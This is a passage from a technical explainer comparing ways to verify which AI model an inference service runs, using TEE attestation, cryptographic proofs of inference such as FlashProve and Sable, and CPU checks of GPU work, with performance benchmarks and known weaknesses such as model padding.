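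Dittmar and colleagues also found behaviour that differed from the published material. Apple's public source code checks the signature on a token that authorises a device to use PCC. When the researchers replaced the signature with zeros, the server still processed the request. They could also use a supposedly single-use token two to five times. Neither flaw exposed a prompt, but both show that reading the published code isn't enough to know how the service behaves.

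A setting could explain the missing signature check. According to a copy of its table of contents on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, Apple's security guide covers properties that Apple can configure while a server is running and files that it distributes from the cloud. If such settings can change what the software does, a log of software images is incomplete evidence unless the evidence covers them too.

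To verify the model's identity, the log must also contain the weight hash. If the log covers only the inference software, the operator could change the model without changing the log. Tinfoil pins the weights to its log, so a swap would appear as a new release.

### Anthropic's published design

In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a white paper on how a developer of large proprietary models could build confidential inference, but it is a design rather than a service customers can use. A year later, *OpenPcc* still called it a high-level overview with no deployable implementation.

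The design has three parties, and none of them has to trust the others with its secrets:

- The model owner, who wants to protect the weights and the architecture
- The user, who wants to protect prompts and replies
- The service provider, usually a cloud company, which wants to host the model and show that it can't read either party's data

The central component is a program in a TEE that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a loader. It proves its identity to a key management system, receives the key for the weights, decrypts the weights and runs the model. Prompts can also stay encrypted until they reach the loader. In a simpler version, the service provider decrypts the prompts first, which still protects the weights but doesn't keep prompts private from the provider.

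The paper recommends writing the loader so that it doesn't depend on any particular model. The parties can then examine one program and use it for many models. But the loader's measurement is the same whichever weights it receives, so a user can't tell from the measurement which model is answering.

The choice of key system determines who could steal the weights. A cloud provider's system is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud account could edit the system's rules and decrypt the weights. Running the key system on the owner's machine removes that risk but makes the owner responsible for checking attestation correctly. For models that need protection from the most capable states, the paper cites a RAND report that requires the key to be created and kept inside a TEE. Even the model owner might then have no direct access to the weights.

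All parties must be able to examine the loader's source code and confirm that the running program matches it. If only the model owner and the service provider can see the code, users have to trust them about how it handles prompts. Publishing the code solves this, and a reproducible build lets each party compile it and compare the result. Where that isn't possible, the paper suggests using analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, or relying on a program that a third party has built and checked.

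Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave several subjects out of scope:

- Training, fine-tuning and interpretability research
- The weights at other stages of their life, such as in an insecure backup
- The security of the connections between GPUs or other AI chips

The last of these is a significant omission for large models, which need many chips. The paper does list physical attacks among the risks of the underlying hardware, but says some of those risks may fall outside the threat model.

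Model substitution is missing for a different reason. The paper defines the threat from other parties as possible access to confidential data, and a developer who quietly loads a cheaper model doesn't gain any. Extending the design to cover substitution would take little new technology, because the loader already has the decrypted weights in protected memory. It could hash them there and put the digest in the report data field, together with the key that encrypts the user's prompts.

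## How much does confidential mode slow inference down?

A well-tuned server usually loses about 1–8% of its throughput, the total number of tokens it generates per second for all users, in confidential mode. Servers with standard inference software have lost 4% to 39% in published tests. Checking which weights are running adds a minute or more at startup but almost nothing to each reply.

### Fast arithmetic, slow crossings

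The GPU does arithmetic at almost full speed in confidential mode. On a B300, Yin and Wang found that a large matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, and a chain of 96,000 multiplications took 0.12% longer. A test of the GPU's own memory ran about 9% slower.

The slow part is the encrypted path through the staging buffers between the CVM and the GPU. In the same tests, one program's copy speed to the GPU fell from 55.5 to 11.3 GB/s. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin et al., 2024) had already traced most of the penalty on the previous GPU generation to data transfer.

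Confidential mode also disrupts the way inference software hides copying time. A program normally puts copies in several queues so that they run at once, but in Yin and Wang's tests, small copies finished no faster with 16 queues than with one. The CPU thread also has to wait for each copy to end before it can do other work. A program can recover some speed by opening several CUDA contexts, which are separate working environments on the GPU. With several processes, the B300 reached 34.2 GB/s.

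These delays add up because a server generates text in many short steps. Each step produces one token for every request in the batch, the group of requests that the GPU processes together. If a step normally takes time T and confidential mode adds a delay d, the share of throughput lost is

loss = d / (T + d)

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a paper from the vendor Confidential AI, reports that a 9-billion-parameter model running a batch of eight requests on a B200 took 4.51 ms per step in normal mode and 6.79 ms in confidential mode. The extra 2.28 ms reduced throughput by 34% (2.28 / 6.79). If a larger batch lengthened the normal step to 20 ms and the added delay stayed the same, throughput would fall by about 10%.

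A faster GPU increases the percentage loss, because it shortens T but not d. Using similar software on both GPUs, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300.

The two papers disagree about what causes the delay. Confidential AI attributes it to the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. The server sent about 185 commands per step, which accounts for almost all of the 2.28 ms. Yin and Wang attribute the delay to six small copies per step, which accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds their test lost. They found that commands didn't explain their results. The tests used different GPUs, models and software versions, so each explanation may be right for its own server. NVIDIA writes that slower commands are often the larger factor.

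### Why the published figures disagree

NVIDIA claims that confidential inference reaches up to 98% of normal performance. Its table shows throughput losses of 1.0–7.5%, with losses of 2% or less in only two of the 14 results.

NVIDIA sells the GPUs, while Confidential AI and Phala, which employs Yin and Wang, sell confidential computing services. All three benefit from showing that good engineering removes most of the slowdown. Chrapek and colleagues work at ETH Zurich, though Intel partly supported their study. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests run for Anonym, a Mozilla company, on a rented Google Cloud machine. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) comes from TU Dresden and two companies, one of which makes the security software tested in the paper.

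The table gives every loss as a share of normal throughput. SGLang and vLLM are widely used inference programs.

| Source | GPU | Model | Workload | Throughput lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 requests at once, tuned SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Confidential AI | One B200 | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 requests at once, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Confidential AI | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 requests at once, tuned SGLang | Under 1% |
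| Confidential AI | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once, tuned SGLang | About 3% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Four models of 26–35 billion parameters | Continuous generation, vLLM | 13.0–27.6% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B | 10 and 5 requests per second | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama2 7B | Various batch sizes and prompt lengths, vLLM | 4.4–7.5% |
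| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | Batches of 1–64, with 128-token prompts and replies | About 26–39% |

Some of these percentages differ from the published ones. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the confidential speed rather than the normal speed. Their figures are useful for planning capacity, since an operator whose servers run 15.0% slower needs 17.7% more of them to do the same work. Schambach and colleagues report an overhead of 35.0–62.8%. The delays they measured between tokens fit this range only if they also divided by the confidential speed, so the range is converted in the table.

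On a single GPU, larger batches usually reduce the slowdown, as the formula predicts. In Schambach and colleagues' tests, confidential mode increased the time between tokens by 35.2% to 73.9%, and the increase tended to shrink as the batch grew. Tinfoil saw increases of over 100% on Blackwell when the server handled few requests at once.

With several GPUs, the slowdown can grow with the number of requests because the GPUs exchange more encrypted data. On eight B200s, Confidential AI measured no slowdown with up to eight requests at once and 5.4% with 64 or more. Encryption slowed large NVLink transfers by 11–18% and made small writes between GPUs take about four times as long.

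The loss can go unnoticed on a server with spare capacity. In Yin and Wang's test with 1.19 requests per second, the GPU had enough idle time to keep up in both modes, so the 1.1% loss is a poor measure of how confidential mode affects the server's maximum output. Near that maximum, a modest loss can cause long waits. With 32 requests at once, Wang and colleagues' larger model had reached its limit in confidential mode but not in normal mode, and the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode, compared with 2.9 seconds in normal mode.

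When a model runs on several GPUs, confidential mode slows short replies more than long ones, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while reading the prompt and much less for each token they generate. With 1,024-token prompts on eight B200s, Confidential AI measured a performance loss of 14.4% for 256-token replies and 1.1% for 2,048-token replies.

The effect of long prompts depends on how the operator splits the model across GPUs. When GPUs shared each attention layer (the part of a model that relates tokens to one another), the performance loss from confidential mode grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For another model, split so that GPUs didn't share attention layers, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as prompts grew.

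**Scheduling.** vLLM normally copies out the tokens from one step while it prepares the next. This saves about 3 ms per step in normal mode but adds about 4 ms in confidential mode, because the copies can't overlap. Yin and Wang turned the feature off with one setting, which raised a 27-billion-parameter model's speed in confidential mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. The model generated 4,522 tokens per second in normal mode, so the change recovered 57% of the loss.

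In another test, moving the wait to a separate CPU thread raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second with 512 requests at once, compared with 6,020 in normal mode. By these figures, the change recovered about half of the gap and brought the server to 92% of normal speed, though the paper describes it as recovering up to 92% of the gap.

Confidential AI reports that a similar change to SGLang cut the loss on a single GPU from 34–39% to under 1%. However, it measured the higher figure on an 8-billion-parameter model and the lower one on a 72-billion-parameter model, whose longer steps would reduce the percentage even without the change. More convincingly, the change cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, which matched normal mode.

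Many of these results need repeating. Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs, although the separate-thread method also raised throughput by 6–7% on an H200. Most of Confidential AI's eight-GPU results are also from single runs, with an error of about two percentage points, but it repeated the 3% result five times in each of two sessions. Running a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100, Wang and colleagues lost 15.0% and Chrapek and colleagues lost at most 7.5%. Nobody has explained the difference. The two groups used different clouds and CPUs, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure where the time went.

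### Loading takes longer

Confidential mode's slower transfers to the GPU matter most when a server loads a model. At the speeds Yin and Wang measured, copying 140 GB of weights to a B300 would take 2.5 seconds in normal mode and 12.4 seconds in confidential mode.

Poor loading software can add much more. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B on a confidential B300. The model's 63 GB should cross in under six seconds even at the reduced speed, so encryption alone can't explain the delay. Yin and Wang sped up loading in stages:

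| Loading method | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Default loader | 287.1 s |
| Default loader with eight threads | 56.8 s |
| fastsafetensors, a faster loader | 36.3 s |
| The same with eight reusable CUDA contexts | 20.0 s |
| The same, opening the contexts in advance and closing them afterwards | 8.4 s |

All five times are for confidential mode, so the 34-fold improvement comes from better software and doesn't measure how much confidential mode slows inference down.

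Slow loading reduces throughput when an operator switches models often. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) alternated between three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one H100. Throughput was 45–70% higher in normal mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31–41%. Once a model was on the GPU, it processed requests equally fast in both modes.

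Restoring saved conversations causes a similar delay. Servers often keep the intermediate results of a conversation in CPU memory and copy them back when the user returns. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 ms in confidential mode. Turning off vLLM's overlapping copies reduced it to 413 ms.

### The cost of identifying the model

The throughput figures above don't include hashing the weights or signing replies. For the 70-billion-parameter model in earlier examples, and an assumed hashing speed of 2 GB/s, the startup hash takes

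140 GB ÷ 2 GB/s = 70 seconds

This is much faster than Duddu and He's system, which would need the eight and a half minutes estimated earlier.

Hashing can become the slowest part of startup once an operator has sped up the loader. Hashing GPT-OSS-120B at 2 GB/s would take about 32 seconds, almost four times as long as Yin and Wang's fastest load.

The server does this once per start, not for each token, because it keeps both the digest and the copy of the weights in GPU memory. For a server that starts once a day, 70 seconds is less than 0.1% of the day, or about 0.8 microseconds per token at 1,000 tokens per second. A server restarted every hour would lose about 2% of its running time.

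A server that uses dm-verity doesn't need this separate hash, but dm-verity slows disk reads. With the 80% slowdown Tinfoil measured, a 60-second read would take 108 seconds.

Duddu and colleagues found in KNOX that signing a reply adds only about 0.1 ms. In *EnclaveX*, creating and checking a software-signed statement about an application took 14.7 ms on average. The standard deviation was ten times as large, so a few slow runs probably account for most of that average.

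Requesting new evidence from the CPU and the GPU took 1.16 seconds. Schambach and colleagues ran the verifier on the same machine and skipped some checks, so a remote client would probably wait longer. For a reply that takes five seconds to generate, a 0.1 ms signature adds 0.002% to the time, while new hardware evidence would add at least 23%.

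## How does attestation compare with cryptographic proofs of inference?

A cryptographic proof can show that a reply follows from a particular set of weights, even if the operator owns every machine and the client trusts no chip maker. Producing one still takes roughly 40 to 100 times as much computing as the inference it covers, whereas attestation reduces a well-tuned server's throughput by a few percent. Most proofs also cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and its outputs may differ from those of the version the operator serves.

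### From committed weights to a proof

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the architecture A (the number, type and size of the model's layers) is public and the weights W are secret.

1. The operator publishes a commitment C to the weights. Like a digest, C fixes W without revealing it.
2. The client sends a prompt x, and the operator computes the reply y.
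3. The operator writes the computation as a long list of equations over whole numbers and records every intermediate value.
4. It commits to these values and produces a proof π that they satisfy the equations.
5. The client runs Verify(A, x, y, C, π), which accepts or rejects.

If the client's program accepts, there are weights that match C and make A produce y from x. The client can check this without the weights or a GPU.

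Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and a random test can catch a wrong product without repeating the work. Suppose a server multiplies P = [1 2; 3 4] by Q = [5 6; 7 8], where the semicolon separates rows, and claims that the product is T = [19 22; 43 51]. The last entry should be 50. The checker picks a random vector v, here (1, 2), and compares P(Qv) with Tv:

Qv = (17, 23)

P(Qv) = (63, 143)

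Tv = (63, 145)

The results differ, so T is wrong. An unlucky choice such as (1, 0) would miss the error, but this almost never happens when the checker chooses from billions of values. This test, known as Freivalds' algorithm, takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion for two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system that uses a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a whole table of numbers to a claim about one random combination of them. The operator then proves the value of that combination from C, so the client doesn't need the weights. The random choices must come after the operator commits, or it could tailor its errors to pass. To avoid exchanging messages with every client, the operator derives these choices by hashing everything it has committed to so far.

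Steps such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions, don't fit into short equations. For these, the operator shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

Proof systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 7, the false equation 3 × 4 = 5 would pass, because 12 and 5 leave the same remainder. Sable uses p = 2,130,706,433 and bounds the numbers in every equation so that false equations can't pass this way. For example, adding up 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers gives at most about 537 million, which is less than p.

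### Mathematics in place of a chip maker

Soundness means an operator can't produce an accepted proof of a false statement, except with negligible probability. Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2^−103 for Sable, assuming the hash function behaves like an ideal random one. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for attestation, because its reliability depends on whether someone has stolen a key or attached an interposer.

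A cryptographic proof doesn't use an attestation key, so extracting one from an Intel server doesn't help a forger. The operator can use any chip, even one with no security features. Relay attacks and model swaps after startup don't matter either, because each proof covers a specific prompt and reply, whichever machine produced them.

The client still relies on its verifier program. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, has a slow verifier and a fast one. The slow verifier is written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, which the team also used to prove that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast verifier is written in C++ and has no such guarantee, though both gave the same result on every test proof. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference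 prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

The second property, zero knowledge, means that the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. FlashProve has this property, but Sable doesn't. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so Sable suits open models. Zero knowledge hides the weights from clients, but not the prompt from the operator, who has to read it to run the model. A client that wants to keep its prompt private also needs a TEE.

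### What proofs cost in 2026

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026 and tested it on a 4-bit copy of Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The table compares FlashProve with Sable and *FlashProve-Next*, which, despite its name, is by an independent researcher, Liang Song.

| | FlashProve | Sable | *FlashProve-Next* |
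| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-0.6B |
| GPU | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 | One RTX 6000D |
| Proving | About 110 tokens per second | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 450 s of GPU time for a reply |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 135 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Checking, on a CPU | 17–21 s | 19 s | 10.8 s |
| Longest context tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens | Not comparable, since it checks samples |
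| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

The FlashProve operator first spends about 39 minutes committing to the model, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests. Help Net Security reports an overhead of about 72 times per GPU, and 94 times at the heaviest load, compared with vLLM on eight H100s. *FlashProve-Next* cites a range of 71–93 times. Both sources compare proving with prefill, the stage in which a server reads a prompt. Generating text usually takes more GPU time per token than reading it, so the ratio would probably be lower for a long reply. Sable's overhead of 41–50 times is measured against a different baseline, its own whole-number inference engine.

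FlashProve's speed also depends on batching. It proves 24 windows of 1,024 tokens together, so at 111 tokens per second a batch takes about 3 minutes 40 seconds. This is acceptable for an auditor but slow for someone waiting in a chat.

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the window. As Solberg points out, it doesn't check random sampling, and a reply the operator cut short passes as a shorter reply. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply to a looser standard, with no measurable loss of speed. Sable covers every generated token, the rule for stopping, and sampling from a seed the operator didn't choose. A 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents to prove at public GPU prices.

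Proofs have become much faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the earlier system VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, which would take FlashProve about 9 seconds at its average rate. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the older zkLLM took 388 seconds in tests for one inference with Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model. The paper's own method commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds and opens a sample of the model's internal values, but it doesn't give a cryptographic guarantee.

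FlashProve is far from a commercial service. It works only with mixture-of-experts models whose architecture is public. According to Infobae, Anthropic warned that the time taken to generate a proof could leak information about the weights. Anthropic hasn't announced any plan to use FlashProve with Claude.

### The proved model may not be the served model

Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU may add in a different order when the batch size changes, so the same prompt and weights can produce slightly different scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then differ.

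A proof needs one exact answer, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two text datasets.

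Over a whole reply, such differences add up. If 93.2% of tokens match and the mismatches are independent, the chance that all 100 tokens of a reply match is

0.932^100 ≈ 0.09%

Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored floating-point replies matched FlashProve's version at every position. An honest operator serving the usual floating-point model would therefore fail an exact check. A looser check would accept its replies but also give a dishonest operator some freedom to choose other tokens.

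The operator can avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version. Its quality may be acceptable, since Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. But the auditor should then test that version too, because the original's results don't automatically apply to it.

The client also needs a link between the auditor's digest h and the commitment C. For an open model, anyone can run Solberg's conversion program on the published weights and recompute Sable's commitment. For secret weights, a TEE could attest the conversion, much as *PAL*M* attests quantization, but the client would again have to trust the hardware. Attestation doesn't require this conversion because the server hashes the files it loads, in whatever number format it uses.

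### Proving samples of a live service

*FlashProve-Next* leaves the floating-point server as it is. While the server answers, added software records values that pass between blocks of the model. The operator commits to this record and to the model's weights, and a background program later proves only a random sample of blocks and generation steps. Each check starts from the block's recorded inputs and allows for small rounding differences, so they don't build up from layer to layer.

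If a fraction s of the computation is wrong, k samples miss it with probability (1 − s)^k. The default setting aims to catch replies in which at least half of the computation is bad. Because the choice of samples comes from a hash, an operator can keep changing its record in private until the samples miss the bad blocks. The design therefore allows for 2^64 attempts and takes 105 samples from each of three groups. For one group, the chance that any attempt succeeds is at most

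2^64 × 0.5^105 = 2^−41

An operator can still pass while skipping just under half of the computation in every reply. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 2,073 samples in total and about 6.6 times as much proving.

In calibration tests on five models, the rounding limits rejected none of 1.85 million honest blocks. Rejecting honest replies would be inconvenient, and an outsider could learn something about the hidden model from which ones failed. Recording the values reduced throughput by 1–13% with a 4-billion-parameter model.

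Proving a reply still takes much longer than generating it, about 103 times as long for the 0.6-billion-parameter model with 153 samples and a random seed from outside. Song suggests proving at most 1% of replies, which would roughly double a service's total computing. No one has yet run a full test on a larger model with secret weights. The run with Qwen3-4B used only six samples, and a quick test with a 30-billion-parameter model revealed parts of the weights and didn't link the result to the server's reply.

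### A large model with little inside

A valid proof shows that the reply follows from the committed weights, but those weights may perform worse than the model the client is paying for. Gong and colleagues call one version of this problem the Hollow-LLM attack. An operator advertises a large architecture, fills it with a small model and padding, and commits to the result. The operator then runs only the small model, and the proof is still valid because the padded model would give exactly the same reply.

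Padding can add layers. In a standard transformer, each layer adds two corrections to its input X, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network:

X_1 = X + (attention output) × W_O

X_2 = X_1 + (feed-forward output) × W_2

If W_O and W_2 contain only zeros, then X_2 = X and the layer changes nothing, whatever its other matrices contain. An operator could therefore declare 80 layers, put a 20-layer model in the first 20, and skip the remaining 60 while serving.

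Padding can also add width. The operator repeats the small model's internal vectors m times and arranges the weights so that every copy goes through the same calculation. With m = 2, a square weight matrix has four times as many entries, but the operator needs to compute only one copy, which takes a quarter of the work that the full matrix would. Neither method requires training.

The attack exploits customers who treat a parameter count as a measure of quality or computing effort. It doesn't break soundness, and it doesn't apply to public weights, since anyone can inspect them for padding.

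A secret weight digest in attestation has much the same weakness, since the client can't see the padding in h. With a proof, however, the operator can compute the reply by a shortcut, because the proof shows only that the large architecture would give that reply. An attested server runs known code that the CPU has measured, and ordinary inference code multiplies every matrix in full, including the zeros. The operator would therefore pay nearly the full cost of inference for a small model's answers. It could still overcharge and would have saved on training. If the server's code is secret or can skip layers, the operator could save on inference too.

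With either method, the best remedy for padding is to test the same weights independently. If an auditor tested h and was satisfied with its answers, padding doesn't change those findings. An auditor with access to the weights, or a program in a TEE, could also look for repeated blocks and matrices full of zeros.

### A CPU that checks an ordinary GPU

A third approach keeps the CPU's TEE but treats the GPU as untrusted. The GPU does the heavy arithmetic, and software in the TEE checks the results. Older designs gave the matrix multiplications to the GPU, checked them with Freivalds' algorithm, and did the remaining steps on the CPU. This worked well for image-recognition networks. In a language model, however, each attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) compares every token with every other, so a 6,000-token prompt produces a table of 36 million entries. Moving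 such tables between the GPU and CPU is slow, and so is calculating softmax on a CPU.

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriAttn, a system in which the GPU also computes the softmax and the CPU checks it. VeriAttn overlaps checking with the GPU's next calculations. When a long conversation no longer fits in GPU memory, the CPU processes part of it directly instead of sending that part to the GPU.

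Tests of VeriAttn used Intel TDX and models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. With 6,000-token prompts, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.6–3.4 times faster than the older design and 3.1–5.2 times faster than running everything on the CPU. With 10,000-token replies, it generated each token 3.9–5.4 times faster than the older design. zkLLM was about 100 times slower than VeriAttn. All of these alternatives are slow, so the results don't show how much speed an operator would lose compared with an ordinary GPU server.

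The hybrid removes NVIDIA's firmware, certificates and attestation service from the trusted computing base. The client doesn't need a GPU report, so an attacker gains nothing by borrowing one. The checks also continue during inference, so they can catch changes to the weights in GPU memory that a startup hash would miss. But floating-point checks have to allow for rounding, which could let very small changes through.

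The client still has to trust Intel, the measured checking program and the physical security of the CPU. Someone with a stolen Intel key could forge a quote and skip the checks. VeriAttn also doesn't try to keep data secret, so whoever controls the GPU can read the prompts and weights. Protecting them would need a separate solution.

### Choosing between them

| | Attestation with a confidential GPU | Cryptographic proof | CPU TEE that checks an ordinary GPU |
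| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the client must trust | CPU and GPU makers, measured code, physical security | Hash functions, the proof's mathematics, the verifier program | CPU maker, measured code, the CPU's physical security |
| Effect of a leaked CPU key | A forger can claim any model | None | A forger can claim any model |
| Cost | About 1–8% of throughput on a tuned server | Roughly 40–100 times the inference | About 100 times faster than zkLLM, but slower than a GPU working alone |
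| What it covers exactly | The files that the server loads | A whole-number model, or samples of a floating-point one | Floating-point results, within rounding |
| Are the weights secret? | Yes, from clients and the host | From clients, if the proof has zero knowledge | Not from whoever controls the GPU |
| Are prompts private? | Yes, if the connection ends in the TEE | No | No |
| Old records after a later break | Doubtful, unless the break clearly came afterwards | Valid, unless the break affects the mathematics | Doubtful, as with attestation |

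The last row matters to a court or regulator that examines a reply years later. A newly published attack on a chip casts doubt on old attestation records, as Fabricked did, but not on a stored proof. If someone finds a bug in the verifier program, the regulator can fix the program and check the same proof again. A break in the hash function would be more serious, though a reliable timestamp could show that a proof predates it. A million FlashProve proofs would take up about 19 TB, so storage is a practical limit.

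For everyday services, attestation is the better choice when someone independent of the operator guards the machines and the client wants its prompts kept private. Of the three, only attestation adds little delay to long conversations with large models. A hybrid could suit a network of mixed GPUs, many without confidential mode, if the client trusts the CPUs and doesn't need secrecy.

A proof is preferable when the operator owns the hardware, has a strong motive to cheat, and the result is important enough to justify the extra computing, such as answers in a safety test or a sample of replies that a regulator chooses. An operator could also attest every reply and prove one in a thousand. With FlashProve's 72-fold overhead, those proofs would add about 7% to the computing. The auditor would have to choose which replies to prove after the operator had sent them, and the operator would have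 to serve a model that the proof covers.
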